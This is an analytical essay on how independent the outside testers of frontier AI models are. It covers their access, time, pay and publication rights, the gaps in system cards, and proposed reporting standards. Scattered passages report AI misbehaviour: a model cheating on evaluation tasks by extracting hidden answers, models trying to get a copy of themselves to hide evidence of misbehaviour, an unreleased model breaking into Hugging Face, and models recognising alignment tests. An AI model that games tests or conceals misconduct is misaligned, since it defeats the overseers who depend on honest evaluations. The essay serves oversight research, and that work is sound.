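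Greater independence can have drawbacks. The US Air Force told the committee that IV&V had found errors that everyone else would have missed, and that the mere presence of a capable team made developers more careful. But it also said that findings took longer to reach the people who could act on them when the verifiers were further from the daily work. The Air Force was describing its own experience, not a measured comparison. ISTQB similarly warns that independent testers can become isolated from developers, and that developers may then feel less responsible for quality.

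### NASA's programme

NASA set up a dedicated independent verification and validation (IV&V) programme in 1993, after recommendations from the National Research Council and the presidential commission on the Challenger space shuttle disaster. More than 275 people work at its centre in West Virginia, according to NASA's *Katherine Johnson IV&V Facility*.

NASA's *Software Independent Verification and Validation* requires independent checks of software for human spaceflight, for projects that cost more than $1 billion over their lifetime, and for those that carry significant radioactive material. It also requires them for some cheaper missions with important payloads, and senior managers can add other projects. The checks should begin no later than the review of the system's requirements, long before there is a finished product to try. NASA's own centre does the work unless the agency approves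 another provider, which can't be part of a company associated with the developer.

The verifiers can't check everything, because the development teams are often at least hundreds of times larger. They rank the software's functions by how likely a hidden fault is and how much damage it could do, and start with the riskiest. They give their findings to the project's managers, who decide what to do next. The verifiers know far more than the payroll office about how the product works, but they can't reject it as the payroll office can.

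NASA sometimes lets a contractor choose and pay an outside verifier. This worried the agency, because the verifier then works for the company whose software it is checking, and NASA may not hear about the risks it is about to accept. *IV&V Surveillance* describes how NASA responded by adding another team to watch the verifier. This team reads the plans, attends meetings and asks for the findings, but normally does no technical analysis of its own. It can tell NASA whether the verification is taking place and whether the results are reaching the right people. This gives NASA some protection, but much less than if it had hired the verifier itself.

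The programme has not always reached the projects it was meant for. NASA attributes the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999, when the programme was six years old, largely to software problems and a lack of comprehensive independent validation. *Independent Verification and Validation of Software*, a 2003 report by NASA's inspector general, found that the agency had not effectively ensured that it assessed how much IV&V each relevant project needed. NASA has since revised its rules several times, but a project that qualifies for IV&V and gets no money from the programme can still ask for a formal waiver instead of paying for the check itself.

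## Who controls access, time, payment and publication

NASA and the IEEE 1012 standard use technical, managerial and financial independence as criteria for software checkers, and the same criteria suit outside testers of AI models. Could an outside tester find a serious fault in a frontier model shortly before launch, confirm that it is real and tell the public without the developer's consent?

Members of a test group can rarely do more than find a problem, because they see only their own conversations. A third-party evaluator can do more, depending on what the developer lets it see, how long it has, who pays it and what agreements it has signed.

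### What an evaluator can see

Outside laboratories often choose their own methods, which gives them some technical independence, but the developer decides how much of the model they can access. There are roughly four levels of access, and an evaluator may have several at once.

| Access | What the evaluator gets | What it can find | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface | The model with its usual safeguards | Harm that a normal user could cause or suffer | Abilities that the safeguards hide |
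| Safeguards removed | The model without its filters, or a helpful-only version | What the model is able to do | Why the model behaved as it did |
| Reasoning visible | The chain of thought the model writes before answering | Signs of cheating, deception or sandbagging | Reasoning the model doesn't write down |
| Internal records | Incident reports, monitoring data, training data, conversations with staff | Whether the developer's own controls work | Anything the developer doesn't hand over |

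The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared what several developers gave the evaluators of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, relying partly on the companies' own survey answers. Google let its evaluators send more requests than customers could, but still capped the number. In July 2026 Axios reported that evaluators often share one connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit. Evaluators who can run fewer conversations are less likely to see rare failures.

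Developers can remove safeguards for evaluators by switching off the filters around a model or by providing a version without safety training. Google switched off the filters for Gemini 2.5 Pro but left its safety training in place, so the model could still refuse questions it was able to answer. OpenAI also gave some evaluators of GPT-5 a version without safety training, and xAI said it had shared such a model. None of these companies reported letting evaluators examine a model's weights or internal activity.

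METR (2026) had unusually good access when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, the model's raw reasoning, answers to a questionnaire about risk, and a version METR calls "railfree" (apparently without guardrails). METR wanted to measure the model's "time horizon", which is how long people take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

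METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it treated the cheating. The time horizon was about 11 hours if it counted those attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, so an evaluator who hadn't noticed the cheating would have reported a result over 20 times higher. When METR discarded the attempts, it got 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded, based on the long-term trend and other test scores, that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI had supplied those scores, so even with this much access METR had to rely partly on the developer's own measurements.

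METR also relied on OpenAI to tell it about incidents inside the company. In some of these, the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported these attempts. It would worry more if future models seemed to behave much better, because they might have learned to avoid detection. METR doesn't think an ordinary pre-release evaluation can determine whether they have, because the evidence is in the developer's internal systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. For example, an evaluator can't tell from a finished checkpoint whether the company monitors the model everywhere its staff use it.

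Developers have started to open some of these systems. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, announced that staff from four organisations would work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo's team of six will stay for four months.

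Transluce's access is narrower than the "employee-like access" Sam Altman promised in September, and its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the two are not comparable. Transluce's staff will see a handful of models, selected tests and a large number of past transcripts. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thought only two could really talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist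 yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

The approved list matters because an evaluator can only ask for documents it knows exist. A colleague at the next desk might mention a test that went badly, but is less likely to if a company representative has to join the conversation.

Developers limit access partly for security. By default, OpenAI gives evaluators only models it intends to release or considers ready for production, and it requires strict security measures for anything more sensitive. Security is a strong reason to restrict access to a helpful-only model, which criminals would want to steal, but a weaker reason to withhold incident reports, which a vetted evaluator could read on the company's premises.

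Confidentiality can also protect the evaluator. If a developer stored an evaluator's questions, it could train the next model to answer them, and the test would lose its value. Anthropic's outside evaluators use a setting that prevents the company from keeping what they type, and Google told the Future of Life Institute that it keeps no record either. OpenAI offers not to keep records on request, where technically feasible.

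### Which version they test

An evaluator who starts early usually gets an unfinished model. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and AISI had an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before release, a developer may train the model further, change its filters, rewrite its standing instructions or let it reason for longer. Any of these changes could remove a fault that the evaluator found or introduce a new one after the tests.

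This makes it hard for an outsider to prove that a model has a fault. Suppose an evaluator reports that an early checkpoint lies about its work, and the developer replies that it has fixed the problem. The reply may be true, but the evaluator can't check it without access to the final version and enough time to repeat the test.

OpenAI reduced the problem with GPT-5 by giving evaluators both early checkpoints and the final candidates. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, outside organisations sent Anthropic summaries of their first findings, and Anthropic tried to reproduce them and compared the results for the early and final versions. This helps show whether a finding still applies to the final version, but Anthropic makes the comparison itself. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI said it had released the same version of its model that went through the last round of safety tests. xAI did not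 name the evaluators, so nobody outside could ask them to confirm this.

### How much time they get

AI evaluators have to fit their work into the developer's launch schedule, whereas verifiers who meet NASA's definition of managerial independence decide when to do theirs. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the newsletter writer miclchen, collects test windows from system cards and evaluators' reports. Miclchen used an AI model for the research and spot-checked the results.

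| Model | Release | Evaluator | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days in the system card, "three weeks" in METR's report |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI | Access began 7 days before launch |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
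| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Many evaluations have no published duration, so those in the table may not be typical. The dates can also overstate how much testing time a developer allowed, because an evaluator that gets access a week before launch may not have a full week to test. Still, every known testing window in the table is shorter than the 20 business days given as appropriate for most such evaluations in the European Union's code of practice.

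Some access windows are longer. Google told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access it gave before a release was between three and five weeks, and xAI claimed more than five. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 four weeks before the release and delivered preliminary results six days before it. If METR had found something alarming, OpenAI would have had less than a week to respond without delaying the launch.

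Three working days can be enough for some purposes. AISI has broken some models' safeguards within hours, and an evaluator with a ready-made set of questions can run it over a weekend. A short window works much less well when the evaluator has to design a new test, for instance because the model behaves in a way that existing tests can't explain.

Anthropic gave Apollo Research one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026 and another on January 26, and launched the model on February 5. Apollo has indicated that it had less time to test than these dates suggest. It expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and decided not to provide any formal assessment. Anthropic reported this decision in its system card.

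Apollo's decision was more useful to readers than a hurried report, because readers might have taken "no serious problems found" as approval. Anthropic also deserves some credit for publishing the decision. But Apollo could only withhold its own assessment and had no power to postpone the launch until the assessment was ready.

Less is public about models released since June 2026. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol lists what OpenAI provided but not how long METR had for testing. The embedded assessments that OpenAI announced in November allow more time, six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo. They also cover training and internal use as well as finished models. By contrast, outside testers finished testing GPT-5 only after OpenAI had deployed it widely among its own staff.

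The developer also has a say in who does the work and what they study. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that METR will set its own priorities when it looks for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, though OpenAI chose the run.

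### Who pays

OpenAI offers to pay all its third-party evaluators in cash, credits for using its models, or both, though some decline. It says that payment never depends on the results, which rules out the most direct conflict of interest.

Developers release several models a year and choose who tests each one, so an evaluator that wants more contracts has a reason to be agreeable. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that because companies give access by choice, "you have to stay on their good side". He attributed short test windows and limited access to this dependence. Axios gave no example of a developer dropping an evaluator because of an unwelcome finding, but such a case would be hard to spot from outside, since a company can choose someone else for its next model.

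Some evaluators refuse fees. METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, although companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens, the units developers use to charge for model use. METR uses the access and tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Transluce is taking no payment for its work at OpenAI, but OpenAI will cover the computing costs and provide devices and desks.

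An evaluator that refuses a fee is more independent because it doesn't need the developer's money to pay its staff. But it still needs the developer's model, and the computing power for thorough testing can be expensive. A developer that supplies computing credits can end a line of inquiry by supplying fewer of them, without disputing the findings. NASA's standard of financial independence would require someone other than the developer to control the computing budget too.

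Goodfire will publish some of its findings, but they are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve their models. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an evaluator that its client may want to buy has a possible sale at stake as well as its fee.

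Funding that doesn't come from developers can raise other doubts about evaluators. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics had attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose donors have funded much research on AI risk. People who suspect the movement of exaggerating the danger may trust these evaluators no more than a developer's contractors.

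Ordinary testers have objected to working for nothing. In November 2024, artists with early access to Sora, OpenAI's video generator, put a working version on Hugging Face for anyone to use. In an open letter, they complained that hundreds of artists were giving a very valuable company unpaid testing and feedback, and that OpenAI had to approve every video before they could share it. OpenAI shut off access within about three hours. It said that participation was voluntary and that the artists didn't have to give feedback or use the tool. The artists went public without the company's consent, but their complaint was about their treatment, not a fault in the model.

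### What they can publish

Professional evaluators have usually signed a contract that would make such a protest risky. In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside evaluators. The excerpts are illustrative, so some evaluators may have signed different terms.

The confidentiality clause covers information such as OpenAI's technology, finances and customers, as well as the terms of the agreement itself and the evaluator's "work product", meaning the results of its own tests. An evaluator bound by this clause can't tell the public what it found or, without permission, explain which rule prevents it from doing so. The clause exempts information that is already public, that the evaluator already had, or that it received legitimately from someone else.

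OpenAI didn't include a clause that says who owns the results. The wording on research suggests that OpenAI sometimes owns them, because either the evaluator "retains" the right to use its work for research and education or OpenAI "licenses back" that right. In both cases the use must be non-commercial and must not reveal confidential information. The evaluator must also submit its work for "review and approval in writing prior to any publication or disclosure".

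The definition of a "non-public model" includes any version or snapshot that OpenAI has not released by the date on which the evaluator wants to publish, and everything such a version produces is confidential. If an evaluator tests an early checkpoint and OpenAI releases only a later one, the early checkpoint apparently remains non-public and its results remain confidential.

Suppose an evaluator tests an early helpful-only version and concludes that it could guide a novice through a difficult step in growing a dangerous virus. OpenAI disagrees and launches the finished model. Under these terms, the evaluator would need OpenAI's written approval to publish its result. It could instead test the released model as a customer, and the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI lets evaluators publish such work without approval if they do it independently. But the released model may refuse the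 question, and it won't show its raw reasoning. The evaluator could then warn the public only about what it could reproduce with the released model, which might be very little.

Waiting for confidentiality to expire wouldn't help much. In one of the excerpts, it generally ends after two years, when the model will probably be obsolete, and trade secrets stay protected for as long as they remain secret. The same excerpt permits disclosures that a law or court requires, so a regulator with the power to demand the result could get it. The evaluator would have to let OpenAI take part in the proceedings and try to limit what became public.

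OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check facts, and that it aims to allow work that improves understanding of safety. METR, Apollo and Irregular have published reports on its models after such a review. Both reasons for review have some merit, since a report on how a model behaves during training could reveal a method that competitors would like to copy, and evaluators do make mistakes. But to correct a mistake, a company only needs to see the draft and reply to it, which is a much weaker power than approval.

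OpenAI seems to have used its power lightly with METR. Its communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, as well as the one on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max the previous November. METR had an informal understanding that the teams would look for confidential material and would not judge its conclusions about risk. METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. It thinks it is reasonable for developers to check for accidental leaks, and it supports experiments of this kind.

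METR warned that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. It told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". An informal understanding works while both sides want it to, and is hardest to maintain when a report could stop a launch. The published reports are also a biased sample. If a developer had ever refused to approve a report, it would not have been published, and the public might not have known to expect it.

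According to the Future of Life Institute, evaluators of Anthropic's and xAI's models can publish their work after the company reviews it and possibly removes parts. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said that its evaluators need no approval to publish once a model is out. Google's outside testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro, whom the company didn't name, chose their own methods but gave Google their analyses and raw data. Google's experts rated how serious the findings were and wrote the internal reports.

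The system card is the developer's own document, so outsiders have less control over what appears in it. OpenAI shows evaluators its summary of their findings before release so they can confirm the facts, but OpenAI decides the final content.

OpenAI's newer terms are better for evaluators in some respects. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes principles from September that give developers time to fix a problem before an evaluator publishes it, and let them ask for redactions. A delay makes sense for a working jailbreak, since publishing it at once would help attackers, but less sense for a finding about deception that users may want to know about immediately.

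Under the November agreement, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how this limits its conclusions. Transluce, which has editorial control over its report, will disclose which requests for access OpenAI turned down. These rights are a clear improvement on a contract whose own terms were secret, because readers can at least learn that something is missing and roughly how much it matters.

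However, the agreement with Transluce leaves a large gap because Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and it will test at least one of these. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. If Transluce found signs of similar behaviour in an internal model, it could raise them with OpenAI's executives and with the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its unredacted findings. While the model stayed internal, the public would hear about it only if OpenAI or its board chose to disclose the problem.

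## What developers report, and what common reporting standards would add

Because developers can often approve or edit what outside evaluators publish, most readers depend on the system card. System cards describe some tests usefully, such as the ChatGPT agent survey, but not others. To judge a user trial or a stress test, a reader needs to know how the developer recruited the testers, what it asked them and how many conversations they had. The reader also needs to know the pass mark, any disagreements, and the reasoning that connected the results to the decision to release.

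### What system cards leave out

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) read 20 reports that developers and outside evaluators published on advanced models between 2023 and early 2025. They gave each report up to two points for how fully it covered each of nine subjects. The average was 1.25 for the scope of the tests and 1.15 for the methods, but only 0.35 for the evaluators' access and resources and 0.15 for how the evaluators were selected and paid. Only three reports gave any information on selection and pay. Twelve reports described the evaluators' expertise, and three described their background.

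Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, looked more closely at three reports from spring 2025. The reports, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, were among the most detailed of their time. The researchers checked each chemistry and biology benchmark (a fixed set of questions with a score) against STREAM, a reporting standard that all three researchers had helped write. Usually two of them graded a benchmark separately, then the group settled any differences. They also invited the companies to object.

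Between them, the reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google met 16 of the 23 criteria, fully or in part. But for a single benchmark, OpenAI's best result was 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic's was 11 of 23 and Google's was 5 of 19. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question, fully describing how testers drew out the model's abilities, and stating what evidence would have changed the conclusion.

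An omission can change what a result appears to mean. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting in virology, which suggests no progress. OpenAI mentioned that it had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, but not that this format might hide an improvement. When the test's makers later used their recommended version, in which the model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

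The reasoning from test scores to conclusions about safety was also hard to follow. OpenAI reported four biology tests for o3, which did well on one and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats but had not reached its "High" category. It didn't explain why these scores fell short or what score would have been enough. Anthropic judged Claude Sonnet 4 to be below its threshold for bioweapons risk, but mostly didn't explain what its thresholds for individual tests meant.

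The models may still have been safe to release, since answering questions as well as an expert is not the same as guiding a beginner through laboratory work. But readers had to trust the companies' judgment on this crucial point. Reed and colleagues accept that a developer may want to weigh all the evidence together instead of following a rigid rule. They suggest that the developer publish, in advance, examples of results that would raise its estimate of the risk.

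Reporting gaps are wider for harms less closely tied to catastrophe. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 183 later sources, mostly by outsiders. The researchers scored the detail from 0 to 3 on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the labour of people who label data and moderate content. Developers averaged 0.72 and third parties 2.62. The comparison favours third parties because the researchers searched for third-party evaluations of these subjects but included developers' release reports even if they mentioned none of them.

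Developers' low scores are still informative, particularly where nobody else has the facts. Only 12% of their reports covered data and moderation labour, and outsiders can't easily find out whom a company employed or what it paid them. Reporting on emissions and bias had also declined. One person at a company told the researchers that the environment had become "a touchy subject", so companies reported nothing.

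More recent work shows little sign of a general improvement. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results, so readers usually had nothing to compare a score with. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in about half of the cases.

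Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave 13 companies an average of 41 out of 100, down 17 points in a year. Some of the fall is due to the researchers making several indicators harder, but the companies also cooperated less. Of those contacted, 30% agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% the year before. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) found uneven progress among 13 organisations and warned that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure.

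Reed and colleagues had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed over time. That may well be true of leading developers' reports on their tests for severe risks, and Anthropic's recent cards are long. But the broader surveys include many companies that publish far less.

### Choosing which results to publish

A developer can also mislead readers with accurate results by publishing only the best ones. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena. Visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to score each model. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private variants there before releasing its Llama 4 models. Developers didn't have to publish the scores of variants they kept private.

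Every score depends partly on luck, such as who happened to vote and what they asked. Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good variants, and luck typically moves each score by about 10 points (one standard deviation). The average score will be about right, but the highest will on average be about 20 points too high. Publishing only the highest score would therefore overstate the model's quality, even though the score is real.

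To test this on the real site, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between the two entries. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise. That is correct, but a developer that can choose between scores benefits from this noise.

The size of the benefit is disputed. Singh and colleagues put it at about 100 points for ten variants in one part of their paper and about 50 points for 20 variants in another, based on a simulation. Arena objected that they had chosen the spread between variants arbitrarily. It estimated that a developer would gain about 11 points from 50 variants with 3,000 votes, and that the gain would disappear as new votes came in. Several of the critics worked for Cohere, which competes on the site, and Arena was defending its own product.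 Arena's estimate seems more plausible for the gain from luck alone. Arena also reasonably argues that private testing helps developers find their best model, since variants often differ in quality.

The bias arises when a developer uses the same votes to choose its best variant and to advertise it. The April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still lets developers test several private variants and get the results privately. If they release one, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version. This should remove most of the inflation, but the public still doesn't learn how many variants did worse.

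During a test phase, a developer might commission five stress tests and describe only the two that went well, or keep retraining a model until it passes a particular test. To rule this out, the developer would have to list its planned tests beforehand and then account for all of them, including any it abandoned.

### One sentence, rewritten

Suppose a developer announces that "external testers found no serious issues". The sentence could describe two friendly consultants who spent an afternoon with the model. It could also describe the following test, which is invented:

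> The developer paid two companies that had worked for it before a fixed fee to attack checkpoint 7 with its safeguards on. They supplied 12 people, of whom eight had broken such safeguards professionally and four had doctorates in microbiology. From March 3 to 14, the testers spent 610 hours and held 4,300 conversations, all in English. They tried to get usable answers to 40 questions about growing and spreading dangerous viruses, and could spend up to $20,000 on automated attacks. The developer had decided beforehand to delay the release if any single method worked on ten or more questions. The best method worked on six. In earlier rounds, the best methods had worked on 23 questions with checkpoint 4 and 12 with checkpoint 6. Two biologists graded every answer separately and disagreed about 9% of them. The developer counted an answer as usable if either biologist did. Three testers considered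 six successes a serious issue. The developer released the model because the result was within its limit and a filter added on March 17 blocked the best method. Nobody has tried new attacks on the filter. The testers need the developer's approval to publish their own report.

The original sentence is still true if "serious" means ten questions or more. But a reader can now dispute it by siding with the three testers, asking what would have happened in Chinese, or pointing out that the public is getting a filter nobody has properly attacked. The earlier rounds could mean that the developer made the model much safer, or that it trained the model to resist these particular testers.

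A similar account of a user trial would explain how the developer picked the users, how many took part, how long the trial lasted, what the form asked and how many people filled it in. This would add perhaps a page to a document that may already have more than 200.

### The proposed standards

STREAM is the most detailed of the proposed reporting standards. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed it with advice from 23 experts and describe it in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. It has 28 criteria in six groups. A report gets one point for fully meeting a criterion and half a point for meeting a defined minimum.

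| Group | What the developer should state | What a reader can then judge |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The ability tested, who might misuse it and how, which scores would indicate danger or safety, and an example question | Whether the test has much to do with the threat |
| Construction and grading | The number and type of questions, where the grading criteria came from, who or what graded the answers, and how far graders agreed | Whether the score is reliable |
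| Elicitation | The exact version of the model, which safeguards were on, and the prompts, tools and other methods used | Whether the model could have done better |
| Model performance | Average or best scores, the margin of error, the number of runs, and results under other conditions | Whether luck or one particular setting explains the result |
| Human baseline | Who the people in the comparison were, how they were recruited and how they scored, or why there was no such comparison | What the score means in practice |
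| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would have overturned it, forecasts, the time allowed for interpreting results before release, and notable disagreements | Whether the conclusion follows from the evidence |

In one of their example answers, McCaslin and colleagues imagine a troubleshooting test on which novices score 60%. The developer has registered in advance that a lower score by the model would be strong evidence that it lacks expert skill, while a higher score would be only weak evidence of danger and would lead to more tests. Readers of such a report would know how the developer had planned to interpret the result before seeing it.

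The third group would also show whether a low score came from a weak model or from its safeguards. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) calls for developers to publish results both with and without safeguards. In its small demonstration, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o had similar knowledge of dangerous chemistry, so a test of knowledge alone would have made them look equally risky. But GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests, and o1 with fewer than 15%.

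Audit cards, the format that Staufer and colleagues propose, cover the circumstances of a test in more depth. They have six fields:

- who the evaluators are, including their expertise and background
- what they tested and for what purpose, and when the result will be out of date
- how they tested it and how to interpret the scores
- what access, computing power, time and money they had
- how they were chosen and paid
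- who reviewed the work, and how readers can get errors corrected

In every field of the card, evaluators should justify their choices and state their assumptions and the limits of their work. A completed card could show readers, for example, that an evaluator had three days to test an early checkpoint, under a contract that let the developer approve the evaluator's report.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 29, 2026) deals mainly with models that carry out long tasks. The first reporting field is the claim, because finding the most a model can do, comparing two models and testing safeguards each need a different set-up. The second is the content of the tasks, and the third is the system tested, including its harness, tools, safeguards and reasoning setting.

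The fourth field is the budget, meaning the number of attempts, time, cost and tokens. In one of AISI's hacking tests, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. A report that gave only the score at 10 million would have made the model look weaker than it was. The fifth field covers how the evaluators drew out the model's abilities and how closely their set-up matches the broader claim.

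The last field is for checks on whether the score is valid. For example, METR's estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 once staff accounted for cheating. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly if a high score might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples it showed signs of recognising an alignment test. Readers need both facts to judge how reassuring the result is.

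OpenAI's playbook is written for outside evaluators' reports and does not commit the company to reporting the same information about its own tests. It also makes disclosure "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", so an evaluator could still have to omit some of that information. The advice is good, and applying it to system cards would be a sensible next step.

Standards writers have given less attention to user trials and stress tests. STREAM's first version covers only benchmarks in chemistry and biology. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that test AI, left red teaming out of its guidance on automated evaluations. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced a draft by NIST, the US standards agency, also dealt with benchmarks and described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". Audit cards and the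 playbook can describe a stress test, but none of these proposals has fields designed for a trial with ordinary users.

### Objections

One objection is that a full report could help criminals. A working jailbreak shows readers how to get around a model's safeguards, and some biology questions themselves contain dangerous information. McCaslin and colleagues would let developers leave out such details if they show them to an independent body, such as a government institute, which then publishes a statement about what it saw. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department (ISED), similarly suggests one version for the public, a fuller one for trusted bodies and the most detailed for the developer. These arrangements solve most of the problem, but the public then has to trust the body that saw the withheld details.

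Published questions can also end up in the training data of later models. Reed and colleagues point out that publishing a single example, with parts blacked out if necessary, carries little risk and still shows readers how hard the test is.

Developers also have trade secrets. A detailed account of how they got the best performance out of a model might help a competitor, and STREAM doesn't require developers to publish proprietary methods. However, much of the missing information has little commercial value. Some of the human scores that Google left out of its Gemini report were already in published papers, and a competitor would probably gain little from learning that 12 people tested a model for two weeks.

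A third worry is that completed forms won't be informative, because safety teams write these reports under pressure to launch and can fill in every box with something vague. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by asking specific questions, such as what experience the question-writers had, and by dropping items of unclear value. Many of their sample answers took only a few sentences. *Evaluation Cards* reduces the work by filling in fields automatically from published sources, but it can't fill in what nobody has published, and the typical benchmark had only 10.7% of its fields filled.

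ISED warns that overly rigid reporting can also encourage gaming. If readers compare companies by their STREAM scores, a developer may put its effort into the easy fields. The fields on interpretation are harder to fill with routine text, because critics can hold a developer to its statement of which result would have changed its conclusion.

### A complete report can still be false

McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM measures only the quality of reporting. A developer can meet every criterion while describing a badly designed test, as long as it gives readers enough information to notice the flaws. They advise against using the score to judge whether a model is safe.

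Readers also can't tell from the report whether the information is true. Some errors are accidental, like the wrongly configured health test in the system card for GPT-6 Astra, and others are deliberate. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars. A longer reporting form would not have prevented that manipulation.

In the hypothetical stress test, the developer could have reported 610 hours when the testers worked 200, or left out a fourth round that went badly, and the account would look just as complete. To detect either, someone would have to see the testers' logs and the invoices, and be able to question the testers without needing the developer's permission.

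## What independent verification would add

Independent verification is a check of a developer's claims by a party the developer does not control, using evidence that could show a claim is false. For example, it could settle whether the testers in the invented stress test worked 610 hours or 200.

### How to verify a claim

Before a claim can be verified, the developer has to state it precisely enough that a verifier could show it to be false. "External testers found no serious issues" is too vague, because the developer can decide afterwards what counts as serious. A better claim would be that, in the March test of checkpoint 7, no single attack method got usable answers to more than six of the 40 questions.

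The verifier then decides what would show this claim to be false, preferably before looking at the results. One recorded method that worked on seven questions would be enough. The verifier might accept a 5% gap between the developer's total hours and the testers' own logs, since people make mistakes on timesheets, but not a gap of 400 hours.

To test the claim, the verifier needs the questions, the grading rules, all 4,300 conversations, and checkpoint 7 with the same safeguards. It should also ask for records not meant for publication, such as the testing companies' invoices. An invoice for a week in February might show a round of testing that the developer left out.

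The verifier can check the grading by sampling. Suppose the graders wrongly marked 5% of the conversations as harmless. A random sample of 100 would have a better than 99% chance of including at least one of them. If only six of the 4,300 conversations were wrongly marked, a sample of that size would have about a 13% chance of including at least one. To look for failures this rare, the verifier should start with the attacks that came closest to working and rerun them on the checkpoint. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so if the developer reported six successful attacks and the rerun produced seven, that wouldn't show that the report was wrong, but 20 would require an explanation.

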